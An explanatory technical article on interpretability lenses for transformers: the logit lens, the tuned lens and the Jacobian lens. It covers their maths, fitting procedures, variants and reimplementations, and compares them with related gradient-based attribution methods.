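# The Jacobian lens and related methods: reading transformer activations through output-token gradients and sparse reconstruction

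## What is a lens, and what did the first ones assume?

In research on language models, a lens is a method for translating a model's internal numbers into words. To produce each new word, a model computes a long series of vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. A lens takes one of these vectors and returns a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Researchers use these lists to follow how a prediction develops and to look for information that the model computes but never writes down. Lenses are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computation.

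The logit lens dates from 2020, and the tuned lens, its trained successor, from 2023. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. This lens uses gradients to find words for a model's activations. Understanding why it was developed requires a rough picture of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and of what the two older lenses assumed.

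### From tokens to logits

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which the logit lens was first tested, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 numbers and the stack has 48 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

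Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what was there:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The running total $h$ is the residual stream, the vector a transformer keeps at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and does no processing itself. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and the paper reports hints that some components do this.

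The residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotated it and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So the 700th number in an activation has no particular meaning. If anything in the stream has a meaning, it is a direction, which is a fixed combination of all the numbers.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token. The product is one raw score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

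$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L))$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. Each logit is the inner product of the normalised vector with one token's row, so it measures how far the vector points in that token's direction. Despite its name, the unembedding matrix does not simply undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, where the unembedding is applied directly to the embedding. The best such a model can do is guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

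### More directions than dimensions

The idea that concepts correspond to directions predates transformers. In older word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had its own direction. Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis, and use the word "feature" for a direction that represents a concept.

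A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, which seems too few for everything a language model must represent. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present at once, but stored more when each was rarely present, using directions that were not all perpendicular. Storing features this way causes interference, in which one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. Interference does little harm if features seldom occur together, and a non-linear step can filter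 out the faint false signals.

It is less certain that large models do the same. *Toy Models of Superposition* is cautious about generalising from its small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a late 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still treats both ideas as unproven. It cites concepts that seem to lie on curved surfaces rather than along single lines, and calls the linear hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

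GPT-2's unembedding matrix has 50,257 rows in 1,600 dimensions, so the rows cannot all be perpendicular. A vector that points towards one token therefore also points somewhat towards others, which is partly why a lens's ranked list of words will contain near-duplicates and some noise.

### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described a simple method in the post *interpreting GPT*. The final step of the model turns the last activation into scores for words, and nostalgebraist applied the same step to earlier activations.

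$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

On GPT-2 the results often made sense. The earliest layers gave nonsense or crude guesses of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction was usually near the top of the list, and the later layers refined the order. After "model with 175", for instance, an intermediate layer's top guess was "million". The model's final prediction was a comma, but the real text had "billion".

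The formula carries an assumption, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, bring out by writing the true output next to it. Let $F_k$ be everything layer $k$ adds to the stream. The model's actual logits are then

$$W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

and the logit lens is what remains after setting every later update to zero. That amounts to assuming that layer $\ell$ already uses the final layer's coordinates, so that the direction for "Paris" halfway up is the same direction the unembedding matrix will look for at the top.

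The logit lens's assumption is roughly right near the end of the network. Only a few updates are still to come, and each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so most of the final vector is already in place. In early layers, dozens of updates are still missing. Later layers also change how concepts are represented, in addition to adding evidence for the same word. An MLP can respond to one direction and write a different one, so a concept can lie along some direction at layer 10 and reach its unembedding direction only at layer 30. The logit lens can't detect the concept in its earlier form.

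nostalgebraist saw the problem and gave an extreme case: a model that carried out GPT-2's computation but rotated the vector arbitrarily at each layer would lose no information, and the lens would return gibberish. Two things push real models away from this. Residual connections make it easy to leave the stream's coordinates alone, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. These are only tendencies, and how far a model obeys them is an empirical question.

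The lens worked better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it did badly on the GPT-Neo models, and Belrose and colleagues later found the same for BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of those two models, the lens's top token was often just the input token. Belrose and colleagues also measured a systematic bias. Averaged over a lot of text, an unbiased readout should give each token the same probability that the model's final output gives it. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by around 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, despite the models' very different sizes.

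The problem persists in newer and larger models. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) ran the logit lens on 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 and found that it revealed almost nothing about the eventual output until a final phase of processing. Across the eight models they studied, that phase takes up about the last fifth of the depth. According to them, the layers in this phase write the winning token into a form aligned with the unembedding matrix. People still use the logit lens because it is easy to apply. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls it a standard readout but also notes its well-documented failure at middle layers.

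### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues set out to repair this by learning a translation from each layer's coordinates to the final layer's:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ handles "representational drift", the change in activation statistics from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, these statistics become steadily less similar as the distance between two layers grows, and $A_\ell$ can undo such a change when it amounts to a change of coordinates.

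The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so as to minimise the expected KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's guess at it:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens},\ell})\big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the actual next word, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. Training starts from the identity, which is equivalent to the logit lens, and a full set of lenses for one model took under an hour to train on a single machine with eight GPUs. The trained lenses were much less biased than the logit lens and predicted better at every depth, including on models where the logit lens had failed.

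The tuned lens achieved its stated aim, but that aim is narrow. Given the prompt "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a model might first arrive at "France" and then at "Paris". "France" is an intermediate concept that the model must work out to reach the answer, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The training objective rewards the tuned lens for predicting "Paris" at any layer, by whatever means, but not for finding "France". Gurnee and colleagues make this criticism and report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output.

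Such readouts can be hard to interpret. Lombardo and colleagues applied tuned-type lenses to their two 32-billion-parameter models. From layer 1 onwards, the lenses' top guess, out of a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, matched the final token about 20% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the earliest layers already contain predictive information in a form the unembedding matrix cannot pick up. That may well be so, but an activation at layer 1 holds little beyond the identity of the current token, and a trained map can learn that "Obama" follows "Barack". Some of the 20% could reflect such word-pair statistics rather than an early stage of the model's reasoning.

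### Gradients and Jacobians

One way to connect an early activation to a late one is to train a map to approximate the output. Another is to take the derivative, which measures how a small change in the early activation affects the late one.

Take two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two outputs, $u = x^2 + 3y$ and $v = xy$. At $x = 2$, $y = 1$ the outputs are $u = 7$ and $v = 2$. Raise $x$ by 0.1, and $u$ goes up by about 0.4 and $v$ by 0.1. Raise $y$ by 0.1 instead, and $u$ goes up by 0.3 and $v$ by 0.2. Dividing each change by 0.1 gives four slopes, and the table of slopes is the Jacobian:

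$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is the gradient of $u$. It lists how strongly $u$ responds to each input, and it points in the direction in which $u$ increases fastest. Multiplying $J$ by any small change in the inputs gives the approximate change in the outputs. This approximation is local, so the error grows with larger steps. For the first nudge, the exact rise in $u$ is 0.41. The slopes also change with the inputs. At $x = 5$, $y = 1$, the top row is 10 and 3.

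In a transformer the inputs are the numbers in an activation at layer $\ell$ and the outputs are the numbers in the final activation. For the largest GPT-2 that makes a table of 1,600 by 1,600. At a single token position it has the form

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connections, which carry a nudge to the stream through to the end. The second term is the response of all the later layers to that nudge. The logit lens in effect keeps only $I$, while the Jacobian lens keeps both terms, averaged over many texts because the slopes differ between texts.

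### Reading a word and using it

A lens reads activations without changing them. To test whether something in an activation affects the output, researchers change it and see how the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to an activation $h$ as the model runs, giving $h + \alpha v$, to push the model's behaviour towards or away from a concept. Ablation removes a direction or component from the activations to see what the model can no longer do.

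A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. It provides directions to test without starting from the vocabulary. The directions don't come with names, so people or other models have to label them using the texts that activate them.

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens this way. They found the directions that most influenced the lens's readout at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, erased them one at a time, and measured the effect on the model's output. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens responds to things the model responds to. But the result describes a trend across many directions, so it doesn't establish whether a particular word in a particular readout has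 the role it seems to have.

A word can appear in a readout without the model using it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a lens may pick this up as readily as anything else. Later layers can also suppress a word that appears partway through the network. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of models counting characters, uses the logit lens to find where the correct answer gets suppressed. Ablation can miss information that the model does use, because a model may store the same information twice and work normally when one copy is removed. So a readout that lists "France" between the Eiffel Tower and Paris is a reason to run an experiment that tests whether the model uses the word.

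## How does the Jacobian lens turn gradients into token directions?

The Jacobian lens averages gradients over a lot of text to get one matrix per layer. That matrix maps an activation from an early layer into the coordinates the unembedding matrix uses.

### From a nudge to a matrix

Take the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and add a small vector $\delta$ to it. The change travels through the remaining layers at that position, and attention can also carry it to later positions, though never to earlier ones. To first order, the final activation at any position $t' \geq t$ changes by

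$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is the Jacobian for one pair of positions. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs with $t' \geq t$, and each layer has one Jacobian for each pair.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general disposition to put a concept into words, and the particular use this prompt makes of the concept. Suppose a text has just asked for the opposite of a word. In that text a nudge towards "hot" may raise the logit for "cold", while in most other texts the same nudge raises "hot" itself. To keep the general part, the researchers average the tables from many texts:

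$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all prompts and, within each prompt, over every pair of source position $t$ and target position $t' \geq t$.

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and then treats the result as the model treats a final activation:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

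If you replace $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix $I$, the logits become $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$, which is the logit lens, so this substitution is a useful test for new code. Two independent implementations, *JLence* and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reproduced the logit lens's scores exactly this way.

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. A standard linear approximation would apply the Jacobian only to the difference from some typical activation and then add a constant, much as the tuned lens adds $b_\ell$. The Jacobian lens has no constant, so $J_\ell h_\ell$ is the sum of what each part of the current activation would contribute to the final layer at its average rate of influence, not a forecast of the final activation. The top words are those the activation is, on average over contexts, "disposed to make the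 model say", as Gurnee and colleagues put it. The same matrix also covers every distance between positions, so you can't tell from "spider" in a readout whether the model is about to say the word or might say it forty tokens later.

### One direction per token

Multiplying the unembedding matrix $W_U$ by the Jacobian $J_\ell$ gives $W_U J_\ell$, whose rows are the J-lens vectors at layer $\ell$, one per vocabulary token. If $w$ is a token's row in $W_U$, the token's J-lens vector is $J_\ell^\top w$.

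Researchers can use a token's J-lens vector both to read a concept from an activation and to steer towards that concept. If we ignore the final normalisation, the vector's inner product with an activation is the token's score in the readout, and the vector itself is the averaged gradient of the token's logit. A small step along the vector therefore raises the logit more, on average, than an equally small step in any other direction.

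The normalisation complicates this slightly. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains can change the order of the tokens, though the division can't. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses J-lens directions for communication between language-model agents, folds the gains into the unembedding rows before multiplying by the Jacobian. Without that step, the directions differ slightly from the ones the readout uses.

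### A model with two words

A made-up model with two-dimensional activations and a two-word vocabulary illustrates how the lenses differ. The unembedding row for "cat" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "dog" is $(0, 1)$. At some middle layer the activation is $h = (3, 1)$. The logit lens gives "cat" a score of 3 and "dog" a score of 1, so it returns "cat".

Suppose that the remaining layers swap the two coordinates:

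$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens returns "dog". At this layer, the J-lens vector for "dog" is $(1, 0)$, which is the logit lens's direction for "cat". Normalisation shrinks $(1, 3)$ to about $(0.45, 1.34)$, which lowers the probability of "dog" from 88% to 71%, but "dog" is still the most likely token.

Now let that swap be the average of two contexts with different gradients:

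$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A small increase in the first coordinate raises "dog" by the same amount in both contexts. It also raises "cat" by twice that amount in context A and lowers "cat" by twice that amount in context B. Averaging over the two contexts cancels the effects on "cat" and leaves the effect on "dog".

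Because of this cancellation, the averaged lens can be wrong about what a direction does in an unusual context. In context A, $J_A h = (7, 3)$, so that context's own gradient favours "cat", but the averaged lens still returns "dog" because it describes what the direction usually does.

In real models, the average Jacobian can also look unlike any of the individual Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared average and individual Jacobians in four open models by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions. They point out that averaging can grossly distort these values.

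Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured how much cancels when Jacobians are averaged over prompts, using a matrix norm under which the identity has norm 1. In Ouro-2.6B, a transformer that runs its 48 layers four times, the average Jacobian has a norm of 1.24 when one layer separates source and target. Across more than one full loop, the norm falls to between 0.13 and 0.3, because the effect of a small change to the activations then depends on the prompt. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, the norm is 0.46 across 39 layers. Its average Jacobian still carried "Italy" across those layers on a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, so some directions evidently have effects consistent enough to survive averaging. The J++-lens in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) averages separately within clusters of activations.

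*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applied the logit lens and the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens gave tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and topped the list from layer 22 to 24, after which "legs" and "claws" ranked highest.

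### Fitting the matrices

Computing 8,256 tables per layer for every sequence would be hopeless, and the published procedure never forms them individually. It relies on backpropagation, the algorithm that neural networks are trained with. After a model has processed a text, one backward pass takes a single number computed from the output and finds its gradient with respect to every activation in the network. The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published uses this as follows:

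1. Run the model on a prompt and store the activations.
2. Choose one dimension of the target activation, add up its values at all token positions, and backpropagate from the sum.
3. At each layer, average the resulting gradients over source positions. This gives one row of the prompt's matrix for that layer.
4. Repeat for every other dimension, then average the finished matrices over all prompts.

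Summing over positions in step 2 saves computation. The gradient at position $t$ already combines how the activation there affects position $t$ and all later positions, and earlier positions contribute nothing. A single backward pass also runs through all the layers, so it fills in the same row of every layer's matrix.

Fitting the matrix takes one backward pass per activation dimension per prompt. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the paper's default corpus of 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each requires about 4.1 million backward passes, although software runs many of them in parallel. The method uses no labels or training objective, so the fitted matrix depends only on the model, the texts and the choice of which gradients to average.

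### A sum where the formula has an average

The pseudocode and the formula differ in one respect. The formula takes an expectation over target positions, and the code adds them up. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, giving every pair of positions equal weight means computing

$$\frac{2}{T(T+1)}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\geq t}\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

while the code computes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\geq t}\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

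Every entry of the code's matrix is larger by a factor of $(T+1)/2$, or 64.5 for 128 tokens. This makes the J-lens vectors longer without changing their direction. The final normalisation divides the factor out, so the readout stays the same.

The factor is visible at the target layer. No layers remain after it, so a small change to the activation at one position changes the output at that position by the same amount and doesn't affect other positions. *JLence* averages over pairs of positions, so its matrix at that layer is $2/(T+1)$ times the identity. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection that follows the official convention, the matrix is exactly the identity.

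The difference goes beyond scale if the prompts vary in length, because the code's sum then gives a prompt of 128 tokens about twice the weight of a prompt of 64. It also goes beyond scale if you read the expectation as an average over the targets of each source position, followed by an average over the sources. Position 1 has 128 possible targets and position 127 has two, so this reading gives more weight than the code does to the last few positions, and therefore to the effects of a position on itself. Normalisation can't correct for that. Even a pure change of scale matters if you steer with vectors at their original length, because the same steering coefficient would have 64.5 times the effect.

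### Which gradients to average

Gurnee and colleagues compared five recipes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing each with both the mean and the median. They measured how often a known intermediate concept appeared near the top of the readout, and how much the model's output changed when they removed the concept's direction. All five performed fairly similarly.

The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 uses the penultimate layer as its target, although the formula refers to the final layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer specialises in calibrating next-token predictions. A penultimate target combined with the mean was slightly better at recovering intermediate concepts. The target layer matters far more in looped models. When Wang and Reid fitted a lens for Ouro with the last layer as its target, it returned punctuation throughout the first three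 loops. Lenses that targeted the end of each loop showed that meaningful content was present from the second loop onwards.

A nudge at position $t$ can change both what a later position copies from $t$ and how much it attends to $t$. An ordinary gradient includes both effects. The frozen-attention variant holds the attention pattern fixed and includes only the change in what gets copied. On Sonnet 4.5, freezing the pattern sometimes increased the effect of ablating the directions, so this variant may be better for interventions.

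The range of target positions seems to matter most. A present-only lens counts a nudge's effect on its own position, while a future-only lens counts only the effects on later positions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the paper, draws a stronger conclusion from its results than the paper does. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he notes that variants restricted to a single token beat the logit lens only mildly, and that counting future tokens explains the rest of the Jacobian lens's advantage.

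Nanda's example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up "basketball" while processing "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A gradient restricted to the current position is therefore unlikely to connect that activation with "basketball", while one that includes later positions is more likely to. But Nanda also reports that the Anthropic researchers, inspecting readouts by eye, find single-token lenses noticeably better than the logit lens in earlier layers. The scores may hide this advantage because they count a concept as found if it appears at any layer, and many concepts persist into late layers, where the logit lens also works.

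An independent test partly supports Nanda's explanation. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) fitted several lenses to Qwen3-8B on the same 200 examples, but averaged over different pairs of positions for each lens. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words (higher is better).

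| Pairs in the average | Multi-hop questions | Multilingual | Order of operations | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16.58 | 40.07 | 12.82 | 18.71 |
| Same position only | 13.28 | 33.61 | 12.75 | 17.07 |
| Later positions only | 16.75 | 30.44 | 6.24 | 15.02 |
| Strongest 20% of pairs | 16.35 | 48.40 | 17.36 | 22.14 |

On multi-hop questions, the future-only lens did as well as the full lens, while the present-only lens's count was a fifth lower, as Nanda's account would predict. On order-of-operations problems, the present-only lens nearly matched the full lens, and the future-only lens's count was half as high. Averaged over the six tasks, leaving out the present lowered the count more than leaving out the future. These results suggest that the importance of future tokens varies with the task, but they don't refute Nanda's reading of the Sonnet results, because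 they come from one fairly small model and a different metric from Anthropic's.

Filtering position pairs gave the best results in the table. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Keeping the strongest 10% or 20% of pairs raised the average count by about 18%, but keeping only 1% lowered it below that of the unfiltered lens. Ostrow and colleagues instead propose weighting the distance between source and target, which produces a family of lenses tuned to quickly or slowly changing information.

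Taking the mean or the median of the Jacobians made little difference on Sonnet 4.5. The choice could matter because some prompts and positions have far larger Jacobians than others, and a few of them could dominate a mean. The most likely to do so are the first few tokens of a sequence, whose activations can be extremely large. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from leaving these tokens out, but doing so helped a great deal on GPT-2 small. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens's typical rank for the model's own next token in early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 when the fit skipped 16 positions, and to 408 when it skipped 32. The logit lens still did better at every layer. The J-lens predicts the next token badly even on Sonnet 4.5, but on GPT-2 it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have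 had an advantage.

The lens needs surprisingly little text. Gurnee and colleagues varied the corpus from 1 to 1,000 prompts and found that 10 were enough to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, with modest gains after that. Nanda considered even the single-prompt lens respectable. The method's justification rests on averaging over contexts, but a single prompt of 128 tokens already supplies thousands of position pairs to average over. As an indication of the remaining noise, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a cosine similarity of 0.987 between lenses fitted on two separate samples of 25 prompts, where 1 would mean identical directions.

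### Code and ready-made lenses

Anthropic released its implementation as *jacobian-lens*, with the prompts from its experiments. The code runs on open-weight models and has two main functions, one to fit a lens and one to apply it. Because the lens is an average, users can fit it on separate batches of prompts and merge the results. The documentation suggests that about 100 prompts give a usable lens. Anthropic describes the code as an unoptimised reference version and does not maintain it.

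Fitting a lens takes anywhere from minutes to most of a day. On an Apple laptop with 64 GB of memory, *JLence* took about 13 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 20 minutes for Gemma 2 9B, using small corpora. Wang and Reid fitted a lens for Qwen3.6-27B on the full 1,000 prompts in about three hours, using at most three data-centre GPUs. Nanda's team fitted one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts in about an hour, using eight GPUs. They report that it seemed to do reasonably well, though they didn't check it much. The fit behind *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, which covered 65 layers of a model with 6,144-dimensional activations, took 18.6 hours on two machines with eight GPUs each.

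Some implementations avoid computing the exact matrix. *jspace-lenses*, which offers a lens for Llama 3.1 8B, starts each backward pass from a random mixture of output dimensions. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the same mixture gives a rough estimate of the entire matrix, and the errors shrink as the estimates accumulate. The lens used 32 mixtures instead of the 4,096 dimensions the exact method needs. A single readout doesn't require the matrix at all. *JLence* nudges the model along the activation in question, measures how the final activations respond and averages over its corpus, which gives $J_\ell h_\ell$ directly. The accuracy depends on the size of the nudge. On Gemma 2 9B, a step of 0.1 produced an error of 0.5%, but a step of 0.001 produced an error of 33% because the response was almost lost in rounding error.

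Mistakes in reimplementing the Jacobian lens are easy to miss. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four incorrect implementations that all produced plausible numbers. One used each layer's input vector, whereas the official code uses the output vector, and its lens still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a published one. The corrected code reached 0.998. High similarities can mislead because the residual connections add the same identity matrix to every Jacobian. The lenses of a randomly initialised Olmo model and the trained one had a similarity of 0.51, which fell to 0.008 after the identity was subtracted.

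Most users won't need to fit a lens themselves. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers pre-fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Its viewer displays readouts and lets visitors swap one concept for another. *jspace lenses* provides five more lenses, including some for Gemma 4. The Olmo collection covers 24 training checkpoints, but for most of them it contains only 32 fixed test directions at one layer, not the full matrices.

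## How do other gradient methods connect activations to output tokens?

The Jacobian lens is one of many methods that use derivatives to relate a model's internal activity to the tokens it produces. Some methods differentiate a token's logit or probability, while others differentiate the whole final activation or the training loss. They also differ in what they differentiate with respect to, and in whether the result describes a single prompt or an average over many.

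### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution needs very little calculus, because the final activation is already a sum of the embedding and every layer's updates. The one obstacle is the final normalisation, which divides by the size of the whole vector. If you measure that size, $\sigma$, on the prompt at hand and then treat it as a constant, a token's logit $y$ becomes a plain sum over the components $c$ that wrote to the stream:

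$$y = \sum_c \frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma}$$

Here $w$ is the token's unembedding row, with the normalisation's gains folded in. The terms add up to the model's actual logit. They predict the effect of an ablation less reliably, because removing one component would change $\sigma$ and therefore every other term. The method also counts only a component's direct contribution to the token's logit. If layer 10 writes "France", and layer 20 reads it and writes "Paris", the method attributes "Paris" entirely to layer 20.

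Logit prisms extend the same idea to earlier parts of the network by also freezing the attention patterns and the nonlinear parts of the MLPs. An attention head's output then splits into contributions from each earlier token, and each contribution splits again into the outputs of the components that produced it. When Gemma 2B, a small open model, named the capital of France, the separation between "Paris" and other capitals came from the attention output at layer 15. One head carried most of that output from the "France" token, and the largest share came from the token's embedding. Freezing everything along this route leaves a linear map from the "France" embedding to the capital-city tokens, and the same map sent the embeddings of other countries to their capitals.

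However, large contributions can be uninformative. In the same example, the embedding added a lot to the logits of the capitals, and the first attention layer subtracted about as much. Gemma 2B uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an input token strongly predicts itself, and the model may be cancelling that effect.

### Gradients on a single prompt

To count effects that pass through later layers, you have to differentiate through those layers. Gradient-times-activation gives an activation $h$ the score

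$$h \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}$$

which estimates how much the logit $y$ would fall if $h$ were zero. Attribution patching compares $h$ with an activation from another prompt instead. In ordinary activation patching, researchers might take an activation from a question about Italy, insert it into the same question about France, and see whether the answer moves towards "Rome". Each layer and position needs its own run, so a 48-layer model and a 20-token prompt need 960. If $h'$ is the activation from the other prompt, attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass:

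$$\Delta y \approx (h' - h) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}$$

The estimate fails where the response is strongly curved. Take a function that equals $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ its slope is zero, so gradient-times-activation gives $x$ no credit, although setting $x$ to zero would take the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

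$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)\,da$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct credit of 1. For any smooth function, the contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. However, the contributions depend on the baseline, which the user has to choose.

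Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, applies integrated gradients layer by layer to split up a token's probability. Direct logit attribution can't do this, because the softmax function isn't additive. With two equally likely tokens, adding 2 to one logit raises that token's probability from 50% to 88%, and adding another 2 raises it only to 98%. The IG-Lens path starts at a baseline activation and runs through the activations of successive layers to the last one. At each point, the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax give the token's probability $p$. The integral of a gradient along a path equals the difference between its endpoints, so the credit for layer $\ell$ is

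$$\text{IG}_\ell = p(h_\ell) - p(h_{\ell-1})$$

IG-Lens's layer contributions add up exactly, but they are differences between the logit lens's probabilities at successive layers, and Nguyen's default implementation computes no gradients. When Llama 3.2 1B answered that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, layer 13 received 0.75 of the probability of "is", and layer 16 received 0.59 of the probability of "anoi", the second half of the city's name. Like the logit lens, IG-Lens can't detect information in a form the unembedding matrix can't read. If one layer computes "Hanoi" in such a form and a later layer converts it to a readable one, the later layer gets all the credit. Nguyen acknowledges that IG-Lens ignores effects routed through later layers. He proposes an ablation test of whether the credited layers matter, but doesn't run it.

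### An exact linear map for one input

Freezing can also turn a whole model into a linear map. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in many open models has the form $A(x)\,x$, a factor that depends on the input, times the input itself. RMSNorm multiplies a vector by one over its size. Attention multiplies what it copies by the attention pattern. Swish, a function used inside MLPs, multiplies $x$ by $\text{sigmoid}(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. Golden holds all these factors at the values they take on the prompt and computes the Jacobian of what remains, the "detached" Jacobian. It has one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and the model's final output vector $z$ is

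$$z = \sum_i J_i^{+}\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. On Qwen 3 14B, the sum matched the real output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, near the limit of double-precision arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, came nowhere close.

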